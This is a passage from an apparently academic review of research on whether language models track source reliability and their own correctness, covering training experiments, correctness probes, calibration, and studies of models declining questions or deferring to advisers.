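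Someone who grew up discounting what a gossipy uncle said may later forget which stories came from him. Her beliefs are more accurate because she discounted him, but she can no longer pick out the doubtful ones. If Pythia is like her, its answers have more warrant on Goldman's theory because a more reliable process formed them, but it has no mechanism for stopping a particular answer and nothing it could use as a ground for one.

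The experiment clearly passes one of the five tests for tacit knowledge, transfer, at least to new people and a new kind of question. A list of separate settings could not produce this result, since the model had no setting for an alias it had never encountered. The experiment nearly passes joint revision. Models trained with different records for a mark treated a whole family of new definitions differently, but the researchers did not correct a mark's record within one model. The probes found no signal in the standard version, which leaves nothing to test for added information or to steer. Double dissociation would also require asking the model to assess its own answers.

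### A source that is right most of the time

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) invented 60 chatbots and trained the now long-superseded 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on two conflicting descriptions of each, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews". For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions with no source, which agreed with one outlet or the other. TechNews matched these in 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of cases, depending on the version of the experiment, and no document stated the percentage. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

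| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 100% | 98% |

When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model sided with it 92% of the time. Copying the frequencies in its training text would have given 75%. The model's behaviour was sensible, because someone who must choose between two sources does best by always choosing the more reliable one. But this means its answers can't show whether it distinguished a source that is right 75% of the time from one that is always right. TechNews was also never the less reliable source, and it sounds like the better authority on chatbots, which might explain the 60% in the top row. The rise from 60% to 92% is the evidence that the model learned.

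This is also transfer, from 40 chatbots to 20 others, and changing the record again has an effect that resembles joint revision. But the model only had to recall descriptions. Berglund and colleagues also tried having the model act on the more reliable source's description, but the early results were inconclusive. They did not look for a signal inside the model.

*Out-of-Context Abduction*, a 2025 paper on how models combine facts from separate training documents, explains both experiments by proposing that the model infers a source is reliable because this would account for the rest of its training text. That could be right about GPT-3, which might have learned both descriptions and chosen between them when asked. It fits Pythia less well, because the failed probes make it doubtful that Pythia used any such conclusion when it answered.

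### Larger models and ordinary training text

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran a related test on a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents that supported a false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. In different versions, the documents cited well-known, credible people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The choice of sources made no difference to how far the model adopted the claim. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced adoption on some measures, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic.

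This is not a failed replication of the work on Pythia, because the sources differed in how credible they looked, and the training gave the model no record of whether they had been right or wrong. All the documents also agreed with one another. For plausible claims, 10,000 documents were enough to produce strong belief, so a source's reputation may have had little left to add with 40,000. Slocum and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own setting.

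Ordinary training text also gives a model fewer clues about reliability than the artificial definitions did, because every definition that Pythia read carried its mark. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy, points out that language models learn from unordered documents with no metadata, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. It suggests that training on documents labelled with their web addresses could help.

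Even when a model clearly prefers some sources, it's hard to find out why. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared models' rankings of news outlets with the number of documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings, which is some evidence that the models weren't just repeating claims in their training text about each outlet's standards. But one phrase is a crude measure, and the researchers had to use public collections of text because the models' training data are not public. The mismatch also doesn't show that the models learned the rankings from how often each outlet was right.

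### Rating a source and acting on the rating

A model that gives a good source and a bad one the same weight might not know which is which, or it might know but not use that knowledge. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these failures with a benchmark called Learn2Discern. They tested 13 models, none newer than GPT-5, on 132 real news sites whose reliability other researchers had scored by combining several published ratings.

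Each trial began with a question that has a numerical answer. After the model answered, the researchers told it that one of the sites had given a figure between a third and three times the true value, then asked the question again. They correlated how much the model changed its answer with the site's reliability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model always changed its answer more for more reliable sites, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlations for the models ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Overall, the changes correlated slightly more with a site's popularity (0.07) than with its reliability (0.03). Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at weighing sources.

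In another version, the models had to rate each site's reliability before answering again. Three correlations then matter:

| Compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's ratings and the published reliability scores | 0.41 |
| The model's changes of mind and the published scores | 0.089 |
| The model's changes of mind and its own ratings | 0.46 |

The models' ratings were only moderately accurate, and the models followed them only moderately well. If a site's real reliability had affected the models only through these ratings, their changes of mind should have correlated with the published scores at about 0.41 × 0.46, or 0.19. The actual correlation was less than half that. The calculation is rough, because the 0.41 compares whole sites and the other figures compare individual answers. Still, the gap raises the possibility that the ratings partly reflected how plausible the site's figure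 seemed. The ratings would then match the changes of mind even if the site's reputation mattered little.

Once a model has answered a request for a rating with "7 out of 10", the rating also becomes part of the text it is continuing, and it may be a new judgement of the kind Stich described. When they weren't asked for ratings, the models hardly used whatever they had learned about the sites. This is the reverse of Model C, which used its signal but could not report it. Learn2Discern therefore does not support tacit knowledge of sources on any of the five tests. The models may also have got their ratings from text that openly describes a site as unreliable, which would count as being told.

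### Reliability stated in the prompt

If models' only problem were not knowing which sources are reliable, telling them which ones are should help. Doing so tests whether a model can use such information once it has it, though it no longer tests for tacit knowledge.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave two small models four-choice exam questions along with a hint from a predictor. The prompt stated how often the predictor was right. Suppose it is right with probability *r* and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. By Bayes' rule, its hint should change the odds of the option it names as follows:

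new odds = old odds × 3*r* / (1 − *r*)

At *r* = 25%, which is chance, the multiplier is 1, so the hint should make no difference. Below 25%, the hint should make the named option less likely. But both models moved towards the named option even when the prompt gave the predictor's accuracy as 25% or 0%.

The models responded to the predictor's stated accuracy, but far too little. By Bayes' rule, a model's odds on the suggested option should be 361 times as high when the predictor is right 95% of the time as when it is right 5% of the time. On average, they were about 4 times as high for Qwen 3.5-2B and about 1.5 times as high for Gemma 4-E2B. (On the logarithmic scale that Guo and colleagues use, these are differences of 1.46 and 0.40, against 5.89 for Bayes' rule.) The models could move away from an option, and did so when a professor said it was *not* the answer. Yet on average they still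 moved slightly towards options suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you".

Training might explain this. Guo and colleagues trained a tiny model on artificial questions with an informative source and an uninformative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow the uninformative source too, but still followed the informative one more. So a model could keep information about reliability even after training makes it more inclined to agree with every hint. Guo and colleagues do not claim that this happened to Qwen and Gemma, and they tested no large models.

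Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table gives the percentage of these answers that the model changed to that option, grouped by the source's accuracy as stated in the prompt.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
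|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

Switching can be reasonable, so Gemma's 58.6% is not necessarily a sign of gullibility. Suppose that, on a question with four choices, a model gives the right answer a 60% chance and one of the wrong options 15%. If a source that is right 90% of the time picks that wrong option, the formula above raises the option's chance to 83%, and the model should switch. If the source is right only half the time, the option's chance rises to only 35%, and the model should keep its answer. Gemma and Claude show roughly this pattern. Ravikiran and Vohra warn that they cannot tell from their figures whether a model defers too much, because they did not measure how confident it was to begin with.

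Qwen's flat row is harder to defend, because a source that is right 20% of the time shouldn't have as much influence as one that is right 90% of the time, however confident the model is. Qwen also followed a subject expert only slightly more often than a student who "guessed" (37.0% against 34.7%). GPT-5.4 barely responded to the stated accuracy either, but it seldom switched at all. It may have been giving little weight to a claim it couldn't check. Small percentages like these are hard to interpret, because Ravikiran and Vohra do not report how often a model would have switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence.

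The larger Gemma was far more sensitive to stated reliability than the smaller one. Size is one possible reason, but the studies also used different questions and measures, and only the smaller model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

### A track record in the prompt

A prompt can also give a model evidence of a source's reliability without stating how reliable the source is. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, showed six models a log of river forecasts by two people in a fictional village. Over 20 weeks, one had been right 18 times and the other 10. All six models rated a new river forecast as more credible when it came from the better forecaster, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale.

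Guan then had the forecasters explain events in the village. Five of the models also favored the better forecaster's claims about hidden natural causes, such as whether a fever came from the goat pens, by 18 to 30 points. For spiritual causes, such as spirits from the burial ground, the difference was at most 6 points. The models gave the spiritual claims almost no credence, which left little room for a difference. But when Guan asked them to answer as residents of a village that believes in spirits, the gap between natural and spiritual causes remained in four of the five. Llama 3.3 70B barely favored the better forecaster even on natural causes.

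The models had to infer which subjects the forecaster was reliable about. This is a practical form of the generality problem, since a good record on rivers is little evidence of reliability on ghosts. The log stayed in the prompt throughout, so the models could use it for every judgement. If it had appeared only in their training data, as the marks did for Pythia, the same pattern would have been evidence that they had learned the forecaster's reliability and could apply it to new questions.

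## Do a model's internal states show whether its answer is right?

The probes on Pythia failed to show which kind of source an answer came from. Probes have worked better when trained to predict which of a model's answers to ordinary factual questions are right. These correctness probes are the main evidence that language models contain information about their own reliability.

### How to build a correctness probe

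Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, built probes for four models with seven or eight billion weights each, using ten sets of questions. For trivia questions, they proceeded as follows:

1. *Collect answers.* They put questions with known answers to a model and let it reply in its own words. Most datasets supplied 10,000 questions for training and another 10,000 for testing.
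2. *Label them.* A reply counted as right if the correct answer appeared in it before any wrong one. They left out questions the model refused to answer.
3. *Record internal states.* They saved the vectors at every layer for chosen tokens. The most useful were the "exact answer tokens", the part of a reply that would change whether it was right, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut.
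4. *Train a classifier.* They fitted the simple formula σ(*w* · *h* + *b*) to the labelled states, holding back a fifth of the training questions to choose the best layer.
5. *Test it.* They measured the probe's AUROC on the test questions.

Small mistakes in these steps can make a probe look better than it is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) describes several from earlier work on Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion weights. In one case, a random split put examples from the same question in both the training and test sets, so the probe had already seen examples similar to those it was tested on. Labels can also be misleading. When Kirin limited replies to 224 tokens, only 60.6% counted as right, but with 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were right. A probe trained on the original labels could have done well just by predicting which replies would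 reach the token limit.

### The first probes

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues asked language models whether their own proposed answers were true and found the models' judgements fairly well calibrated. They also trained models to predict whether they would know the answer to a question. A year later, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a model's internal states for true and false statements about several subjects. It could tell true statements from false ones on a subject that was not in its training data. But Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with changes as small as adding a negation, and accuracy fell by roughly 20%, as Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) report in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*.

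### Where the information is

Orgad and colleagues found that a probe's performance depends heavily on which token it uses. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question, before the model began its reply, had an AUROC of 0.76. The AUROC was 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer.

The 0.76 must come from the question, since the model had not answered yet. Someone listening to a quiz can often guess which questions a contestant will miss from how obscure the questions are. The rise to 0.85 suggests that the states at the answer also carry information about that particular answer.

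The researchers compared the probe with two simpler methods. One used the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other showed the model its answer and asked whether it was true. The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method in their main comparison.

| Method | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama 3, trivia | Llama 3, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
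| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Asking the model | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

In the first column, the probe scores 0.85 and asking the model scores 0.74. This gap may reflect the thousands of labelled examples the probe had from the same dataset, since the model had none when it was asked. The gap therefore doesn't establish that the model encodes more about its errors than it states. The comparison does show that the probe adds information beyond these token probabilities, but without a classifier that uses only the text of the question and answer, it can't show whether the probe adds information beyond that text.

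### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Orgad and colleagues also had the models answer each question 30 times, used the probe to score the replies, and kept the one with the highest score. This method could select Hartford as the capital of Connecticut even if a model answered New Haven 20 times and Hartford only 10. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it improved accuracy on every task they tried. It made little difference on trivia questions that the model usually got right, but accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some other groups, including questions that the model mostly got wrong. They concluded that a model may encode the right answer and still give a wrong one.

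Some of the gain comes from how the questions were grouped. If a group contains only questions where the model's most common answer is wrong, almost any other way of choosing an answer will beat picking that one. The grouping can't explain the improvement on each task as a whole, though.

These gains don't show that a model encodes the right answer when it writes a wrong one. The probe scores "Hartford" using the states from a run in which the model wrote "Hartford". In the runs where it wrote "New Haven", its states might have contained nothing about Hartford. The experiment does support the weaker claim that a model's states often differ between right and wrong answers to the *same* question, because a probe that only recognised easy questions would give all 30 replies about the same score.

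Kirin used logic puzzles to test whether a model's internal states show if its answer is right. A probe on the first 48 tokens of Ouro's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, against 0.515 for token probabilities. But on a further 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities combined with simple facts about each puzzle did about as well as the probe. When Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

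That is a small sample, and the signal was strongest where the wrong answer came sooner, so it may partly reflect how soon the model would answer. A second language model, trained to make the same prediction from only the 48 tokens of text, did about as well as the probe, so much of the information was available in the text itself.

### Better calibrated or better informed?

A probe can be more accurate than a model's outputs without having better information about any particular question. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on questions with two possible answers, using GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both long superseded. For GPT-J, accuracy was 61.8% for the outputs and 62.5% for the probe on questions from web searches, 84.1% and 88.6% on science questions, and 50.4% and 71.0% on factual claims.

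They trace much of this advantage to calibration. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 hard questions, but "yes" is right for only 45 of them. A calibrated probe would give "yes" a probability of 0.45 each time, so it would answer "no" to every question and be right on 55. Its accuracy would be ten percentage points higher than the model's, even though it couldn't distinguish between any of the questions.

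If models regularly knew the truth and said something else, the probe should often be confidently right when the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues found a significant number of such cases only among the factual claims, where the probe also made many errors. When they trained GPT2-XL itself on the right answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 and 4.0 points on two of the datasets and lost by 1.7 on the third. So the labelled examples may explain much of the advantage probes have over questioning a model that hasn't been trained on them.

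Calibration alone can't explain the results of Orgad and colleagues, because rescaling a model's confidence scores leaves its AUROC unchanged, as with Sharp and Inflated. But a probe could improve the ranking by learning that the model is overconfident about certain topics, which requires no information about individual answers.

### Recall or truth?

Even a probe that distinguishes individual answers may be detecting something other than whether they are right. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it has learned. A model that has often encountered Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may draw on that association both when it says correctly that he worked there and when it says falsely that he was born there. If it has learned nothing about someone called Brenda Johnston,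 it is only guessing when it says that she was born in Portland.

To separate these two kinds of error, Cheang and colleagues blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If the model's predictions changed a lot, they classed the error as driven by an association. Llama 3 8B answered 3,506 of their 12,293 prompts correctly. Of its errors, 1,406 were driven by an association and 7,381 were not. They then trained and tested detectors separately for each kind of error, with the following AUROCs:

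| Method | Guesses | Errors driven by an association |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, which anyone can look up without access to the model's internals, detect guesses almost as well as the probe does. For errors driven by an association, page views and probabilities are no better than chance. The probe scores a modest 0.69 on these errors, but that result is more interesting than its 0.93 on guesses because fame does not explain it.

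A signal based on recall would therefore miss learned mistakes such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. Errors driven by an association are also more common on subjects people are more likely to ask about, making up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of answers about the least popular. Orgad and colleagues' results are consistent with a signal that misses learned mistakes. Their probes identified questions on which a model gave many different answers (AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.90) much better than questions on which it kept giving the same wrong one (0.59 to 0.67).

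A probe also cannot show whether strength of recall is information about the model's reliability or, like Heal's spare heart, only part of what makes its predictions good.

### Has the probe learned the property itself?

A flexible classifier might work out a property from a model's states even if the model had never computed it. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this called a control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on arbitrary labels instead of the real ones.

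For questions about capitals, she could toss a coin for each country, train the probe to predict heads or tails from the model's states, and test it on new questions about the same countries. Nothing in the model corresponds to the coin tosses, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If the probe were 85% accurate on the real labels and 80% on the coin tosses, memorisation could explain most of its success. If it were 52% accurate on the coin tosses, the 85% would be better evidence about the model.

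Researchers often use linear probes for this reason. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites Hewitt and Liang to support the view that such probes are too simple to learn the task themselves. But a linear probe with 4,000 weights can easily memorise coin tosses for 200 countries. It is safer to test the probe on countries that were not in its training data.

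A control task tests where a probe's information came from but not what that information is about. A probe that had actually detected a country's fame would therefore pass, because the model does contain information about fame.

Some researchers have tried to find a model's representation of truth without using labels at all. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed searching for a score that behaves consistently. If *p*(yes) is the score when the model reads a question followed by "yes", and *p*(no) is the score when it reads "no", then a score for truth should satisfy

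*p*(yes) + *p*(no) = 1

and should be close to 0 or 1. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that arbitrary features can satisfy these conditions too. For example, a score could give "yes" 1 and "no" 0 whenever a question mentions a river, and the reverse whenever it doesn't. It would be perfectly consistent and confident, and it would have nothing to do with truth. As with bootstrapping, someone has to compare the score with the facts.

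### Transfer to other kinds of question

A general signal of correctness should work on questions unlike those used to find it. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most scores were above 0.5, but none could be lower, because a probe that ranked answers backwards scored as highly as one that ranked them correctly. The probes rarely did better than the best method based on token probabilities. The main exceptions were between datasets that require similar skills, such as different sets of factual questions.

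Azizian and colleagues found much the same with seven datasets and three models. Probes trained on general-knowledge questions worked on one another's datasets, but probes did not transfer well to or from biology and maths. Training a probe on all but one of the datasets did not fix the poor transfer to the remaining one.

The researchers explain this by comparing the directions of the probes' weights. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, which the researchers call near-orthogonal. That is a loose use of the term, because two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would nearly always have a cosine very close to 0, so a cosine of 0.4 would indicate considerable overlap. Similarity of direction also accounted for only about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred.

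More recent studies of small models have mixed results. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) covers five models with up to eight billion weights and three sets of questions. The cosine similarity between the directions for any two sets was at most 0.31. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares probes with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. For a Llama model, probes beat the baseline by 18.9 points on the dataset they were trained on and by 15.2 points on others. For a Gemma model and a Qwen model, the transferred probes did worse than the baseline on average. The Llama result is an exception, but these studies don't show that transfer has improved in general.

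Probes are better at recognising whether a statement the model is reading is true. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements comparing the sizes of two numbers. The probes were 97% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, while a classifier that used only the wording was 49% accurate. The probes would probably not transfer this well unless the model encoded something fairly general about truth.

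But when the training statements all said "larger" and the test statements all said "smaller", the probe for a model with 13 billion weights was right only 7% of the time, as if it had detected which number was bigger rather than whether the statement was true. For a model with 70 billion weights, accuracy was 55%. Accuracy also depends on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes at early layers misclassify almost all negated statements, a problem that disappears in the middle layers.

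A probe that can tell true statements from false ones may not detect a model's own mistakes. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its states will presumably represent "Sydney" as true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Lu that uses cases where the facts conflict with a model's own judgement. That work finds that transfer alone doesn't show that a probe detects correctness.

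### Questions that nobody could answer

A model can also be uncertain because a question has no definite answer. Its next-word probabilities will be spread out after "My favourite colour is", however much it knows. Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues tried to distinguish this kind of uncertainty from ignorance in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). They used a much larger model as a stand-in for what could be known, and trained probes on a smaller model to predict where the larger one would be more confident. The probes succeeded, including on kinds of text they had not been trained on. They come closer to measuring the model's own limits than a probe that detects hard questions does, although the larger model can be confident and wrong.

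Signals that a question is unanswerable have the same problem with transfer. In *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), probes on six models transferred well between two sets of maths problems, and between two sets of questions about a passage. But probes trained on SelfAware were near chance on one of the maths sets. SelfAware includes matters of opinion and questions without a scientific consensus, according to *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

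### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write out long working, often with several provisional answers, before they settle on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split this working at words such as "wait", had another model mark each provisional answer right or wrong, and trained probes on the internal states at the end of each piece. For a reasoning model based on Llama 8B, the AUROCs were:

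| Probe trained on | Tested on school maths | Tested on harder maths | Tested on logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Harder maths | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Logic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the probes don't transfer reliably between maths and logic, but the table is slightly more encouraging. A probe trained on logic reaches only 0.67 on logic, and the probe trained on harder maths scores only 0.04 lower. The logic probe also does better on maths than on logic. The two subjects may share a signal that is weaker, or harder to read, when the model is solving logic problems.

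These figures could also reflect the text, since a model that is going wrong may hesitate or change course more often. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two Qwen3 reasoning models on hard maths problems. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Both gaps were smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as a requirement. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved the predictions, so the states did carry some information that those features missed.

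They also tested whether the probe could tell different kinds of failure apart. They restarted the model many times from points along its working to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In some failed attempts, a single step, such as a sign error, ruined a solution that could have succeeded. In others, the model could have recovered at any point but still ended with a wrong answer. For the larger model, the probe gave 81% of the ruined attempts at least an even chance of being right, compared with 47% of the recoverable ones.

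A second probe, trained differently on the same internal states, reversed this pattern and scored the ruined attempts lower. Both scores came from those states, so there is no special reason to treat either as the model's own estimate of its chances of success. None of the individual probes tested could find the step that ruined an attempt better than a rule based only on the length of the working.

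### Containing information and using it

For many kinds of question, correctness probes can recover information about whether an answer is right, so models contain that information in Agolli's sense. The probes are unlikely to be detecting only difficulty, given the comparisons within a single question, or only fame, given the score of 0.69 for errors driven by an association. They seem to recover a collection of signals for different skills, much of which overlaps with the token probabilities or the text.

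As Model B illustrated, even a perfect probe can't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use that information. Liu and colleagues point out that a probe's failure is just as inconclusive, because the model might rely on a feature that the probe missed.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) intervened in a model trained on a number puzzle rather than only probing it. They found that disabling as few as three attention heads, the separate units within the model's attention layers, could stop it from checking its answers.

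## Does the model use this information, and can it report it?

Disabling three attention heads stopped a puzzle-solving model from checking its answers, but that result doesn't show whether ordinary models use signals of their own reliability. Testing that requires giving a model a choice that should depend on how likely it is to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied the choice between answering and declining. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, none of which is still a leading model. They asked for single-digit answers, so most of the models couldn't reason in words first.

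### Declining to answer

In Phase 1, each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers took the probability the model gave its chosen option and rescaled it to fit the model's accuracy on another 1,000 questions. In a separate request, they showed the model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The models couldn't decline to answer in this phase, so neither the probability nor the rating could simply reflect a decision to decline.

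Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. The researchers then compared how well its Phase 1 confidence and three rival explanations predicted which questions it declined.

| Predictor | What it measures | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|
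| Confidence | Rescaled probability of the chosen option in Phase 1 | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | How often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 other runs | 0.019 |
| Wording and topic | Ten numbers that summarise the question's meaning | 0.017 |
| Available knowledge | How closely Wikipedia text matches the question | 0.005 |

Pseudo-R² is 0 when a predictor does no better than the overall rate of declining, and it rises as the predictions improve. A value of 0.106 is modest, but the rivals do much worse, so GPT-4o wasn't just declining questions that looked hard. With confidence as the only predictor, the fitted formula is

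chance of declining = σ(2.75 − 4.87 × confidence)

This gives a 78% chance of declining at a confidence of 0.3 and a 16% chance at 0.9. Declining and answering are equally likely at about 0.56. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues put that point at 0.77 using a formula that also includes difficulty, so the exact point is uncertain.

Choosing which questions to answer improved GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly. It got 63.7% right (637 questions) in Phase 1, when it had to answer them all, and 69.1% (300 questions) of those it chose to answer in Phase 2. If it would again have got 637 right by answering everything, it would have correctly answered about 337 of the 566 questions it declined, or 60%. GPT-4o's choices depended on its confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly and prevented errors much less effectively than those of the imagined Model C.

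Phase 2 also does not establish whether an internal state was responsible. A model's option probabilities are nearly part of its output, so they might predict well only because one pattern in the outputs correlates with another.

### Steering confidence

In Phase 3, the researchers therefore changed Gemma's internal states directly. They took questions that Gemma had answered correctly and calculated each one's margin, which was the probability of Gemma's best option minus the probability of declining. They built a steering direction from 25 questions with high margins and 25 with low margins, then pushed Gemma's states in that direction or the opposite one on 500 other questions.

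Gemma declined about 28% of the questions without a push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

Next, the researchers asked how the pushes worked. A push might change how confident Gemma was, or it might change its policy, meaning how readily it declined at a given level of confidence. They estimated each route with a mediation analysis, which measures how much a push changes some intermediate quantity and how much that quantity changes the outcome, then multiplies the two. About 67% of the effect went through confidence and 26% through policy. (The shares need not add up to 100%, because the formula for declining is not linear.)

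Much of the 67% follows from how the researchers measured confidence. Gemma always output the digit with the highest probability, so it declined exactly when the fifth option was the most probable. Suppose that the best answer to a question has a probability of 0.30 and declining has 0.34, so Gemma declines. A push changes the figures to 0.41 and 0.25, and Gemma answers. The researchers would record a shift in confidence of

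(0.41 − 0.30) − (0.25 − 0.34) = 0.20

This shift is the change in the gap between answering and declining, and Gemma's decision depends entirely on whether that gap is positive or negative. The shift would therefore explain most of the change in decisions whatever the steered state represented. The steering direction has a similar problem, because the researchers chose the questions they built it from using the probability of declining. It could represent "pick option five" as much as "I may be wrong".

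Probes on Gemma's states in Phase 1, just before it answered, give a less circular result. Gemma had no option to decline at that point, yet the probes helped predict which questions it would decline later, even after the researchers controlled for both the option probabilities and the ratings (AUROC 0.77). The states therefore contained something related to Gemma's later decisions that neither measure of confidence fully captured.

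That extra information doesn't seem to be about whether the answer was right. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same states reached an AUROC of only 0.59. What the probe added to the two measures of confidence didn't help predict when Gemma would decline (0.51). Kumaran, Daw and colleagues conclude that Gemma's decisions depend on its confidence and not on any privileged access to the truth. So there is good evidence that an internal state affects whether Gemma answers, but weaker evidence that this state is a reliability signal.

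### Following a stated threshold

Evans's rat could do only one thing with its "belief" about the poisoned food. A model that used its confidence more flexibly would decline more often when someone asked it to be careful. Phase 4 tested this by telling the models to rate their confidence silently and to answer only if that rating was above a threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100%.

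All four models declined more often as the threshold rose. For GPT-4o, the threshold alone gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11, and adding its Phase 1 confidence raised this to 0.24. The table shows how the models combined confidence and threshold. A model that followed the instruction perfectly would give its confidence a weight of 1 relative to the threshold. At 80% confidence, for example, it would be equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold was 80%.

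| Model | Weight on its own confidence | Even point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B | 1.05 | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 1.49 | 67% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.66 | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 1.80 | 46% |

DeepSeek came close to following the instruction. GPT-4o was far too cautious at 80% confidence, where it would usually decline to answer even if the prompt told it to answer above 60%.

The models showed some of the flexibility that Waights Hickman requires of implicit knowledge, since they combined their confidence with a goal that changed from one prompt to the next. But the prompt included an instruction to consult their confidence and the number to compare it with. A model would show more flexibility if it worked out its own threshold from the consequences of a mistake.

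The behaviour also depended on the prompt's wording. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma decline most often at a threshold of 100%, although 13 of the 20 worked fairly well. They left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of their analysis because it declined only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. Some models may therefore use their confidence in this way only with certain prompts, and others may hardly do it at all.

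### Giving way to advice

Confidence should also affect whether a model changes its answer when someone disagrees. Suppose that a question has two options, the model gives its own answer a probability *p*, and an adviser who is right with probability *r* picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model's answer is right becomes

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*]

which is above one half exactly when *p* is greater than *r*. So a model that used its confidence well would give way when it was less confident than the adviser was accurate. Against an adviser who is right 70% of the time, it should keep an answer it is 80% sure of (63% after the advice) and drop one it is 60% sure of (39%).

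Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, tested this with questions about the latitudes of cities. Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes, then read the answer of an invented adviser whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers described the results with an S-shaped curve that relates the model's initial confidence *x* to its chance of changing its mind:

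chance of changing = *a* / (1 + e^(−*b*(*x* − *c*)))

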